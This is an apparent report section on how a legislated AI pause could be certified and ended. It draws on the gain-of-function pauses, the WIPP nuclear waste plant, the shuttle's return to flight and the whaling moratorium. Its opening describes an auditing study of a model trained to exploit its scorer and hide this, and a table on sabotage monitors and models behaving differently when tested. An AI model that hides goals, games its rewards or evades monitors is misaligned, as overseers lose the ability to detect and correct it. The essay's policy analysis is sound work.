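They can measure some related things. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. A criterion based on such a test would therefore have to specify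 the auditors' access as well as how many goals they must find.

| What researchers can measure now | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|
| Share of deliberately planted goals that auditors find | Whether they would find a goal that arose by accident in training |
| Hours that expert attackers spend without getting past the safeguards | Whether a larger or more patient group would succeed |
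| Share of sabotage attempts that monitors catch when researchers tell a model to sabotage its work | Whether monitors would catch a more capable model with its own reasons |
| How often a model misbehaves in simulated tasks | Whether it behaves differently when it knows that the task is real |

All four results also describe existing models, whereas ending a pause would let companies build stronger ones. Bad results would still be informative, because if auditors cannot find goals that researchers planted on purpose, nobody should expect them to find goals that arose by accident. The legislature could reasonably use such measurements as minimum requirements, and then ask the board to judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The board would still have a good deal of discretion, but less than it would have with no requirements. This approach also fits Finke's grading of preparedness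 as an accurate condition but not an easy one to verify.

### The gain-of-function pause

When a danger is this hard to measure, officials tend to rely on procedure. The US government did so with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or another microbe to give it new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2012 two research groups published experiments that made a dangerous bird flu transmissible between mammals. In 2014 government laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu. That October the government stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals (U.S. government, 2014). It asked scientists with existing grants or other funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

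The pause was to last until the government had finished a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. Nobody had to show that the experiments had become safer. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the government, would draft recommendations, and the National Academies would hold a conference to discuss them. The plan allowed nine months for everything, including writing the policy, but it took three years and two months.

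The board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, and concluded in 2016 that a small subset of the experiments might be dangerous enough to need extra review. In January 2017, shortly before President Obama left office, the White House issued its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*. An agency could end its own pause once it adopted a review mechanism consistent with the guidance. The mechanism had to apply eight principles to each project, including that the researchers could work safely and that no equally effective, less risky method was feasible.

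The Department of Health and Human Services published its mechanism on December 19, 2017. The National Institutes of Health, which belongs to that department and funds much of the research, lifted the pause the same day (NIH, 2017). The advisory board had studied the danger, but the White House wrote the condition for ending the pause, the department met it by publishing a six-page document, and the funder announced that the pause was over.

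#### How critics judged the exit

Scientists who wanted to resume their research were relieved, and some critics saw progress. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had argued for much stricter evaluation, called the new process a small step forward. But he thought the principle that no safer experiment could answer the same question would rule out almost nothing. A researcher who asks whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets can always say that no safer experiment would answer that with certainty, so the criterion "will always be satisfied", he said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins, praised the new review but wanted to see it working before the moratorium ended.

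Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, objected that the rules required only that the risks be "justified" and did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh them. Francis Collins, the head of NIH, described the change as modest because NIH had already exempted, case by case, ten of the 21 projects the pause had stopped. He called the policy "just a way of regularizing the process" in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The 2014 statement had allowed exceptions when the head of the funding agency judged that the research was urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

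Inglesby's worry looks reasonable in hindsight. By September 2022 the department had reviewed only three proposals under the new system. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that funders had to refer any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, but had no standard for deciding what that meant. There may have been very few such projects, or NIH may have been reading the phrase narrowly, and outsiders could not find out which. Funders also did not have to follow the reviewers' advice. GAO recommended a clearer standard, but its *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the department had not adopted one by December 2025.

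#### The second pause

In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension, and again tied its end to the completion of a document. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* says that the suspension should last at least until officials complete a new policy. They had 120 days to do so, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, but they took more than 14 months.

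Even that did not end the suspension. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) keeps the suspension in place until agencies have written their own guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy fixes some earlier weaknesses. A single review body will serve the whole government, and it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers say their work raises no concern. But its recommendations to the funder are still only advisory.

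Forty projects that lost funding in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely cause of a man-made pandemic. Lipsitch told the same publication that the new wording could prove too lax or too strict.

Both pauses ran well past their planned end, though no one had found that the danger was still too high. The delay harmed researchers, not the officials who were late with a policy. A procedural criterion can therefore prolong a pause needlessly as easily as it can end one too early. An AI pause set to end when a new regulator had adopted its rules would carry both risks.

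### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The United States buries some of the waste from its nuclear weapons programme in a salt bed more than 600 metres below the New Mexico desert. The Energy Department built and operates the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) there, but could not open it on its own authority. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to certify that the plant met published disposal rules, and to renew the certificate periodically until the plant closes, as EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* explains.

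The rules limit how much of each type of radioactive material may escape over 10,000 years, scaled to the amount of waste in the plant. Total releases must have less than a one in ten chance of exceeding the limit, and less than a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times the limit. If nobody disturbs the site, the yearly dose to any person nearby must also stay within 15 millirem, roughly a twentieth of what an average American gets from natural sources.

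Nobody can observe 10,000 years of releases in advance, so the Energy Department has to calculate them. Its models cover how the salt creeps, how water moves through the rock, and how often future oil drillers might puncture the site by mistake. EPA's criteria set some of these inputs in advance. For example, the department must assume that drilling will continue at the average rate of the past 100 years. Before certifying the plant in May 1998, EPA also made the department repeat its calculations with different values for some inputs that EPA doubted. The predicted releases went up but stayed within the limits.

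This is probably the closest existing model for a substantive exit condition for an AI pause. One body prepares, another certifies, and the standard is a published number even though nobody can observe the outcome directly. The legislature in the invented case could ask the agency to show that the chance of losing control of a permitted model is below some limit. But geologists can drill into the salt and measure how easily water passes through it, while alignment researchers would have to base their estimate on guesses, which the board could only replace with its own guesses.

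#### What the certificate did not cover

On February 14, 2014, a drum of waste burst underground. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid, and the litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. Plutonium and americium escaped into the tunnels, and a small amount reached the surface through leaks in the ventilation system. More than 20 workers inhaled or swallowed traces of the radioactive material. The plant did not resume burying waste for almost three years or accepting shipments for more than three.

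EPA's certificate was accurate, but it covered only what would happen to the waste once it was sealed in the salt, and the drum burst while the plant was still being filled. EPA had independently and carefully reviewed the next 10,000 years. Worker safety and daily operations were mainly the responsibility of the Energy Department, which ran the plant and so largely supervised itself in the 15 years after certification. New Mexico's permit for hazardous chemicals prohibited waste that could catch fire, but the state relied on the sites that shipped the drums to describe the contents correctly.

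EPA renewed the certificate in July 2017, in its third such review. The renewal was consistent, because one burst drum hardly affected the long-run calculation, but it would have seemed strange to people who had taken the certificate to mean that the plant was safe.

A finding of readiness for AI could have the same gap. The board might correctly certify that auditors can find hidden goals, and a year later thieves might steal a newly trained model from a company with poor security. Every published criterion should come with a list of the dangers it doesn't cover and the name of whoever is monitoring them.

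#### Five-year reviews in practice

The law requires the Energy Department to demonstrate compliance again every five years from the arrival of the first waste in March 1999. EPA's first renewal decision, *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2006), appeared about two years after the five-year mark. The next three came 20 to 40 months after theirs, and EPA completed the latest in May 2022.

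The old certificate stays valid during these delays, so EPA can take its time without closing the plant. That works because the plant changes slowly. An AI model can be out of date within months, so a review that finished three years late would be assessing technology that nobody uses any more.

### Staggered review

Staggered review spreads the decision to end a pause over several dates and several people. In the invented case, the board could assess defences against misuse every March and methods for finding hidden goals every September. A good result in either review would relax one part of the pause. For example, the March review might let more companies use existing models, and the September review might raise the training cap.

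Set dates, such as the five-year hearing in the 2021 rules for police monitors, make a decision harder to avoid. But the FDA's experience suggests that deadlines can also rush a certifier. Frequent reviews reduce this problem because a board that isn't sure can say no without making everyone wait another five years.

Overlapping terms keep one government from choosing the whole board, but it may still choose a majority. If nine members serve six-year terms and three seats come up every two years, a government that lasts four years can fill six seats. If the terms last nine years and one seat comes up each year, the same government can fill only four. Overlapping terms protect the board only if the government can't dismiss members early. Long terms also help because a member who will be on the board for years after the pause has less reason to prolong it.

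Relaxing the cap in steps lets researchers examine a model slightly more capable than the last before the cap rises again. No test during the pause can provide this evidence, because nobody is allowed to train such a model. If each step triples the permitted computing power and reviews take place every six months, seven steps are enough for a thousandfold increase and take three and a half years. Barnett and Scher would also begin with the safer uses, allowing narrow AI systems for biology and medicine during a moratorium and widening the list as researchers understand AI better.

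Steps are useful mainly if the board can reverse them. It can lower a training cap again, but it can't recall a model whose files are on thousands of computers, or make engineers forget a better training method. The early steps should allow training in secure facilities and leave the public release of model files until much later. Reversing a step is also politically difficult once a company has built a data centre for the higher cap. The board could make reversal easier by announcing, when it grants a step, which test results would lead it to cancel that step.

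Staggered review has its own weaknesses. Two individually harmless steps may be dangerous together. For instance, a company might have both more users and a more capable model, and neither the March nor the September reviewers would have considered the combination. Small steps also attract less attention than a single big decision, which helps a patient lobbyist who needs only one more tripling each time. Once a year, the board should review every restriction it has relaxed so far and consider whether it would relax them all again.

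### What happens if nobody decides

A pause can be set to expire unless somebody renews it, or to continue until somebody ends it. People who prefer the default outcome can get it by blocking every proposal, so an expiry rule helps those who want to resume and a continuation rule helps those who want to wait.

The default also affects which proposals the others will accept. The political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that a committee with sole control over proposals can get more of what it wants when the fallback is worse for the voters. Suppose the legislator with the deciding vote wants the pause to last two more years, and dislikes each year over that as much as each year under it. A committee makes one offer, which the legislature can only accept or reject. Under the continuation rule, everyone expects the pause to last ten more years if the legislature rejects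 the offer.

| | Committee wants the longest pause | Committee wants the shortest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Just under 4 more years | 0 years |
| Continuation | 10 more years | 0 years |

If the pause expires by default, a cautious committee can get an extension of almost four years, because the deciding legislator slightly prefers that to an immediate end. A committee that wants to resume proposes nothing and lets the pause lapse. If the pause continues by default, a cautious committee proposes nothing and gets its ten years. But a committee that wants to resume can propose an immediate end, and the deciding legislator accepts because ending two years early seems better than ending eight years late. A default of indefinite continuation can therefore cause a premature release, because legislators fear they will never get another chance to end the pause.

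Real legislatures allow amendments and often require more than a bare majority. Each extra vote required or veto allowed makes the default harder to change, whatever that default is, which is why the moratorium in the Data Center Moratorium Act would be so hard to lift.

#### The Internet tax moratorium

An expiry date does not reliably end a moratorium. In 1998 Congress barred state and local governments for three years from putting new taxes on Internet access. It then extended the moratorium eight times and made it permanent in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*.

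Early extensions lasted from two to seven years. The Tax Adviser (2015) describes much debate before the 2007 extension over whether to renew the moratorium, make it permanent or let it end. Later extensions were shorter, including one of 11 days, and Congress put most of them into spending bills that it had to pass to keep the government open. It put the permanent version into a trade bill, which the Senate passed by 75 votes to 20, The Tax Adviser reported. A government finance officers' group complained that supporters "actually snuck" the permanent language into an unrelated bill (Bond Case Briefs' *GFOA Secures Wins in End of Year Federal Legislation* (2016)).

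The expiry dates had some effect. States that already taxed Internet access had an exemption, and each extension was a chance to bargain over it. In 2004 Congress added high-speed connections over telephone lines to the moratorium but left out Internet phone calls, and it asked its auditors to study the effects on state budgets. The moratorium had lapsed in November 2003, and Congress took about a year to restore it. States could have passed new taxes during the gap, but Congress might have canceled them.

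In theory, the expiry date favoured the states, which only had to block a renewal. They lost because Internet companies and their customers formed a much stronger coalition, and because blocking a renewal meant blocking a spending bill. By one estimate, the moratorium may cost state and local governments up to $6.5 billion a year.

The tax moratorium suggests that an expiry date makes everyone renegotiate on schedule, and that the better-organised side tends to win. Technology companies wanted the moratorium to last, whereas most AI companies would want a pause to end, so an AI pause with an expiry date would not necessarily become permanent too. In the pause's fourth quiet year, the AI companies would probably be the better-organised side.

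#### Silence and refusal

Neither default has to apply in every case. The pause should continue if the board reports on time that the audits failed. But if the board misses its deadline, the legislature has learned nothing about the audits, and treating the silence as a refusal would reward the board for not working. The law could instead send the evidence to a second certifier with 90 days to answer, and require the legislature to hold a recorded vote if that certifier is also late. The July 2026 policy on pathogens also gives reviewers 90 days, but only "to the extent practicable", so its deadline is a target rather than a default rule.

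An expiry date could still apply to the agency's budget. If the budget ran out on the review date while the cap stayed in place, the staff would lose by delaying and the companies would gain nothing from a deadlock. Preparation could then stop while the pause continued, so the legislature would need to fund essential work for a few months beyond the date.

### Changing the criteria during a pause

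Any criterion written in the first year will need changes, and the power to make them is almost as valuable as the power to certify that the criteria have been met. OpenAI wrote its own requirements after its pause had begun, when it knew what meeting each one would take. The Preparation Agency could instead prolong the pause by adding a requirement whenever it came close to meeting the existing ones.

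EPA changes the criteria for the waste plant by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final rule. EPA says it published the criteria in 1996 and revised them in 1998, 2004 and 2014. The 2014 revision began with a request from the Energy Department, which operates the plant and wanted simpler barriers between the filled chambers and the rest of the mine. The department could ask for an easier requirement, but it had to give its reasons in public and wait about three years for EPA to decide.

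The government has rewritten its criteria for pathogen research more abruptly. It replaced the 2017 rules with a new policy in 2024, and replaced that one in July 2026 (ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The latest version seems to cover all pathogens, not only those that might cause a pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology said the new policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). An outsider can't tell from the policy's text whether officials learned that these experiments were more dangerous than they had thought, or became less willing to accept the same danger.

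Both are legitimate reasons to change a rule, but different people should decide on each. Only the legislature should be able to move the pass mark from nine models in ten to all ten, because how much danger to accept is a political question. How to measure the danger is a technical question, so the board could change the test itself after publishing its reasons. The agency and the companies should be able to propose either kind of change but not make it.

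Suppose that in year three the audits catch 93 hidden goals out of 100. A month later, an agency researcher shows that a model can split a goal into pieces that the audits miss, and the director asks for a new test. This could be a real discovery or an excuse to prolong the pause. The board could ask an outside group to reproduce the result, and ask the director what evidence would have led the agency to propose an easier test. The board should also publish the results under both tests. If the audits pass the old test and fail the new one, legislators can see that only the change of test is keeping the pause in place and judge whether the reason for it is good enough.

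A change to the criteria also deserves more trust if it is proposed before anyone knows the results than if it comes just after a pass or just before a company's expected failure. The board could bar changes to the criteria for the three months before each review, except to fix a flaw that would make the test meaningless.

The direction of past changes is a weaker clue. If honest amendments were equally likely to make the exit easier or harder, an agency's last six would all make it harder by chance only once in 64 times. But honest amendments may make it harder more often, because researchers who attack safeguards find new weaknesses more often than they find that an old worry was groundless. The board could deliberately look for changes that make the exit easier by asking at each review which requirements no longer give it useful information, and removing them.

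## The finding of readiness and the decision to resume

Even if the Readiness Board applies sound criteria honestly, the legislature has to decide what to do with the board's finding. NASA once resumed flights after an independent group had found that the agency had not met all the conditions. The governments that regulate whaling, in contrast, have kept a moratorium for more than 30 years after their own scientists finished the work requested of them.

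### The space shuttle's return to flight

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. NASA grounded its other shuttles. The board that investigated the accident made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttles flew again. Spaceflight Now reported that Sean O'Keefe, then the head of NASA, promised to follow them to the letter.

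These 15 recommendations served as exit conditions. In July 2003 NASA set up an independent task group to check whether it had met them. The Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (June 2005) reported that NASA had met 12. The other three were unmet because the tank could still shed foam that might cripple a shuttle, NASA had no long-term plan to strengthen the shuttles against impacts, and astronauts had only a limited ability to repair damage in orbit. The tank engineers had kept to NASA's debris limits, but NASA later found that the shuttle could not withstand as much as those limits assumed.

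The group refused to say whether the next flight would be safe, because it considered that judgment NASA's responsibility. It also wrote that NASA's failure to meet three recommendations did not mean the shuttle was unsafe. NASA's managers accepted the remaining risk, and Discovery took off on July 26, 2005. A one-pound piece of foam about three feet long broke off the tank. It missed the shuttle, and the crew landed safely two weeks later. By then NASA had grounded the fleet again (Harwood 2005, *Foam loss grounds shuttle fleet again*).

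The foam came from a ramp that shielded pipes and cables on the outside of the tank. NASA had replaced the front ten feet of the ramp before the flight, and the piece came off the part it had not replaced, according to NASA's *External Tank Tiger Team Interim Report* (2005). Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's manager, later said "We were lucky" in *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005). He also said that this foam had not been among the top risks NASA expected.

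The task group was right that the tank could still shed dangerous foam, but its co-chair, Richard Covey, thought that NASA was handling risk appropriately and had to fly to learn some things (Kestenbaum (2005), in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*). The flight did reveal a fault that more than two years of work on the ground had missed, but seven people were on board at the time.

#### Seven dissenting members

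Seven of the group's 25 members were much more critical. Their criticism in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) predates the launch, so the foam loss did not influence it. They objected most to the way NASA set launch dates. After the accident, NASA always had a launch date no more than about 12 months away, and often only three or four. Engineers therefore chose whatever they could finish in time. Many said they would have chosen differently if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for two years. For example, NASA picked the sensors for inspecting the shuttle in orbit before it knew how small a hole they had to detect.

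When a requirement proved too hard, managers tended to drop it. They stopped requiring in-orbit repair of the shuttle's heat shield for the first flight once it was clear the method would not be ready. In February 2005 a senior manager told a design review that items "don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody in the room objected. NASA sometimes sent the task group unfinished paperwork and asked what it would take to pass.

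Crippen and colleagues also questioned the 15 conditions themselves. NASA had promised to meet them all without first comparing the dangers they addressed with others it already knew about. NASA might have made the shuttle safer by spending some of the money elsewhere.

The certifier in this case received worse evidence because the deciding body kept announcing dates. The same could happen during an AI pause if the legislature kept promising that companies could resume in six months. The Preparation Agency would have a reason to use whatever audit methods it could finish in that time, and might still be using them three years later.

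#### The "no-go" votes of 2006

Before the next launch, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against flying because they were worried about the foam over 37 metal brackets on the tank. NASA's engineers had rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning that they expected a piece of foam to do catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that no shuttle had ever flown with a system rated so badly.

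Michael Griffin, who had replaced O'Keefe, decided to fly anyway. He told reporters that "advisors advise" and the Administrator decides (SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006)). He disputed the rating because shuttles had flown 114 times with these brackets, which had caused neither of the two shuttle losses. He also argued that the foam endangered the shuttle but not its crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue flight arrived. NASA also needed the shuttles to finish building the station before retiring them in 2010.

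O'Connor and Scolese signed the flight certificate as "no-go" but added by hand that they did not object to the launch. O'Connor explained that the risk was too high for the shuttle programme to accept by itself, but that Griffin had the authority to accept it. He also agreed that the crew would be safe enough. Signing this way left the technical finding intact, so Griffin could not claim the safety chief had approved the flight, and everyone knew who was responsible for it. The weakest part of the argument was the rescue plan, since the rescue shuttle would have had the same brackets.

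Discovery returned safely in July 2006, and so did the 20 flights after it, the last of them in 2011. Their safe return doesn't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, all 21 would still return safely about 81 percent of the time.

### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. Its members did not know how many whales were left and had struggled to manage the hunt, according to *Whither Whaling?*, an editorial in a scientific journal. They also agreed to assess the effect on whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits, the commission later recalled. They did not say what finding would end the moratorium.

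Under the *1946 Whaling Convention*, each government has one vote, and changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Governments needed that majority to adopt the moratorium on commercial whaling and would need it again to end it. If between 25 and 75 percent of votes favor commercial whaling, neither side can change the limits.

The commission's scientists spent years devising a method for calculating safe catches. It would ban hunting of any whale population below 54 percent of its natural size and set quotas that let populations grow to more than 70 percent. The scientists' committee backed the method unanimously, but in 1993 the commission declined to adopt it. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, complaining that the commission had treated its scientists' advice "with contempt" (The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*).

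The International Whaling Commission accepted the method a year later but did not let anyone use it. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) first required members to agree on inspections, surveys of whale numbers and keeping total catches within the limits. Members would then have to write all of this into the binding rules, which takes a three-quarters vote. The resolution also stated that it authorised nothing contrary to the moratorium.

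#### Both sides' reasons

The demand for inspections was reasonable, because even a perfectly calculated quota does not protect whales if whalers lie about how many they kill. The commission had recently learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches, including large numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

Some governments wanted more than inspections. John Gummer, the British minister responsible, told Parliament that he would not discuss a return to whaling without a much more humane way of killing whales (Hansard, 1993). The steps listed in the 1994 resolution did not cover killing methods, so completing all of them might not have won Britain's vote. The Independent reported that Britain, the United States, Australia and their allies aimed to extend the moratorium indefinitely, however healthy whale stocks became.

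Pro-whaling governments answered that the convention existed to manage the hunt. Gummer agreed that it was not meant to abolish whaling. Uncertainty about the stocks had been a main reason for the moratorium, and the scientists now had a method that allowed for that uncertainty. But Hammond said that adopting the method did not commit anyone to ending the moratorium, and that inspection and humane killing still needed debate. A letter in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the commission. The writer added that nobody outside the committee had yet established that its simulations were right.

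In 2000 the International Whaling Commission was still working from an unfinished draft of the inspection rules, and in 2006 its members accepted that the talks had reached an impasse. Members who opposed all whaling had little reason to finish the rules, because that would have removed their best argument for the moratorium.

Japan made a serious attempt to change the limits in 2018, and also proposed that a simple majority be enough for future changes. Its proposal got 27 votes, with 41 against and two abstentions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018*, 2018). It needed 51 under the three-quarters rule, but would have failed even under a simple majority. The rule would still stop the whaling countries from changing the limits if they won only a narrow majority.

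Countries that lost these votes could still hunt. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium, as the convention allows, and authorised commercial catches in 1994 and 1995, according to the International Whaling Commission (1995). Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. At a meeting that ended in October 2026, a resolution that could have led back to commercial whaling did not reach a vote (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

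Whether the whaling moratorium has become a needless delay depends on its purpose. If it was meant to stop whalers from wiping out whales, the scientists had done most of their part by 1994, and inspection was still missing. If it was meant to stop people from killing whales at all, no finding about whale numbers could justify ending it. Governments with different aims could all vote for the moratorium in 1982 because they did not have to agree on what would end it.

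Some legislators might vote for an AI pause because they fear losing control of AI, and others because they fear mass unemployment. If the Readiness Board later certified that auditors could find hidden goals, the legislators worried about jobs would still have no reason to vote to resume. They would be entitled to refuse, but companies and safety researchers would have spent years meeting a condition that was never going to be enough. The legislature could reduce this risk by listing every purpose of the pause in the original law.

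### Binding and advisory certificates

NASA and the whaling commission could both reject their experts' findings because those findings were advisory. The legislature could give the Readiness Board more than an advisory role.

| Type of certificate | If the board finds readiness | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Legislature decides | Legislature decides |
| Binding only against resuming | Legislature decides | Pause continues |
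| Binding unless overruled | Pause ends unless the legislature votes to keep it | Pause continues unless the legislature votes to end it |
| Fully binding | Pause ends | Pause continues |

#### The case for a binding certificate

Legislators in the first year of a pause can't know what pressure they will face in the fourth, but they can be fairly sure of facing some. Many countries have a similar problem with interest rates, and let a central bank set them because a government facing an election would be tempted to cut them. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government free to decide again each time can do worse, by its own standards, than one that commits in advance, because people anticipate what it will do.

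If AI companies expect legislators to give in, they will spend money on lobbying that they could have spent on safety. They have more reason to help the agency meet the conditions if they know that only the board's finding counts. A binding certificate also reassures people who fear that a pause would never end, so they may be more willing to accept one.

#### The case for leaving the decision to elected bodies

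Deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people choose between options, not between levels of risk. A danger that is acceptable when the benefits are large may therefore be unacceptable if a safer alternative exists. Griffin's decision depended on whether the crew could shelter on the space station and how soon the shuttles would retire, neither of which affected how likely foam was to fall off.

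Suppose the board is 93 percent sure that AI is ready, and legislators accept that figure. By the threshold formula given earlier, legislators who consider premature release nine times as bad as needless delay need 90 percent confidence, so they would resume. Those who consider it 19 times as bad need 95 percent, so they would wait. Board members cannot tell from their expertise in AI whether nine or 19 is right, and voters have not chosen them to decide. Finke points out that governments could also disagree with an expert council about how to weigh large-scale unemployment against the danger of rogue AI.

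Separating the facts from the values is hard. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A board that signs a finding of readiness makes this kind of judgement. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists could report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough.

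Jeffrey's approach would still help. In the first year, the legislature could vote on the required confidence, and the board could later report its estimate without deciding whether it was high enough. That would let elected officials make the main value judgement and still commit in advance. But it would work badly if two honest boards could look at the same evidence and report 60 percent and 95 percent, because the legislature's choice of board members would then matter more than its choice of threshold. Such disagreement seems quite possible with AI alignment.

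#### What a binding certificate would have done

A fully binding certificate might have worked badly in both earlier cases. The task group considered it impractical to stop the tank from shedding any debris, so under a binding certificate the shuttle might never have flown again and the space station might have stayed unfinished. The whaling scientists had finished only the method for setting quotas, so a binding certificate from them could have restarted commercial whaling before anyone could check the catches.

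The United States has closed military bases using a certificate that binds unless Congress overrules it. For about a decade before 1988, members of Congress had blocked nearly every major closure to protect jobs in their districts. Under the new system, an independent commission draws up a list of bases. If the administration accepts the whole list, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the whole list within a set period. Congress let all five lists through between 1988 and 2005.

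This procedure worked because most legislators wanted the savings but did not want to vote for closures. It also made acting easier than doing nothing, and that bias toward action would be risky if premature release could be catastrophic. The legislature could therefore reserve the procedure for small steps, such as the first tripling of the training cap, and hold a full vote on anything it could not reverse.

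A finding that AI is not ready deserves more protection. The law could prohibit any relaxation of the pause after such a finding unless the legislature first voted openly to change the condition. Legislators could still accept a risk that the board would not, as Griffin did, but they couldn't pretend that the board had agreed.

### How many approvals

The legislature could also require more than one certificate. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which a project needs several approvals with those in which any one unit can approve it. Requiring more approvals stops more bad projects but also more good ones.

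Suppose two certifiers must both approve before the pause can end. Each wrongly approves 10 percent of the time when AI is not ready, and wrongly refuses 20 percent of the time when it is. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve when AI is not ready is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But the chance that both approve when it is ready is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, so the pause wrongly continues in the other 36 percent of those cases.

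The table compares this rule with others. The last two columns give the average loss per decision, counting a wrong hold as 1 and assuming that AI is equally likely to be ready or not.

| Approvals required | Wrong release | Wrong hold | Average loss if a wrong release counts as 9 | Average loss if it counts as 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 10% | 20% | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| Either of two | 19% | 4% | 0.88 | 9.43 |
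| Both of two | 1% | 36% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Requiring two of three certifiers to agree makes both errors less likely than relying on one, because the other two can outvote a certifier who is mistaken. It also has the lowest average loss if wrongly ending the pause is nine times as bad as wrongly prolonging it. If it is 99 times as bad, requiring all three to agree is best. People who think AI could cause human extinction therefore have good reason to want unanimity, even though it would wrongly prolong the pause almost half the time.

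A wrong hold matters less if the certifiers review the decision again soon. With four reviews based on fresh evidence, two certifiers who must both approve would wrongly hold all four times in about 1.7 percent of cases. They would wrongly release at least once in about 3.9 percent, compared with 34 percent for a single certifier. Frequent reviews therefore strengthen the case for requiring several approvals each time.

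#### Certifiers who rely on one another

Certifiers may be less careful when they know that someone else is checking. If each of two certifiers relaxed until it wrongly approved ending the pause 30 percent of the time, both would do so 9 percent of the time, which is hardly better than one careful certifier.

In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer identified a subtler problem with requiring unanimity, using the example of juries. A juror's vote to convict matters only if every other juror also votes to convict. A juror who realises this may conclude that the others have seen strong evidence of guilt, and ignore their own doubts. In theory, juries that must be unanimous can therefore convict more innocent people than juries that decide by majority. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested this in a laboratory in 2000. Many people voted to convict against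 their own evidence, but unanimous juries still convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries. The danger may therefore be smaller in practice, but each certifier should still record its finding before seeing anyone else's.

### When certifiers make the same mistakes

The figures so far assume that certifiers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each certifier is as accurate as before, but that in half of all cases they all reach the same verdict for the same reasons, and in the rest they judge independently.

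| Approvals required | Wrong release and wrong hold, independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 19% and 4% | 14.5% and 12% | 10% and 20% |
| Both of two | 1% and 36% | 5.5% and 28% | 10% and 20% |
| Two of three | 2.8% and 10.4% | 6.4% and 15.2% | 10% and 20% |

When certifiers share half their verdicts, requiring two approvals cuts wrong releases only from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. Even requiring 100 approvals would not bring the rate below 5 percent, because when a shared verdict is wrong, every certifier is wrong. If they share every verdict, adding certifiers raises the cost without reducing wrong releases.

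A shared funder can cause this by giving two certifiers the same reason to delay or hurry. It may also make each of them less accurate, in which case the table is too optimistic. Shared data can mislead even certifiers with no such incentive. The shuttle task group relied largely on NASA documents, and NASA estimated foam damage using a chain of computer models. According to Crippen and colleagues, these covered how foam came loose, how it moved through the air, where it went, how much impact the shuttle could take and what the damage would do. Uncertainty in one model carried over into the next, so three panels using the final estimates would have shared the same errors.

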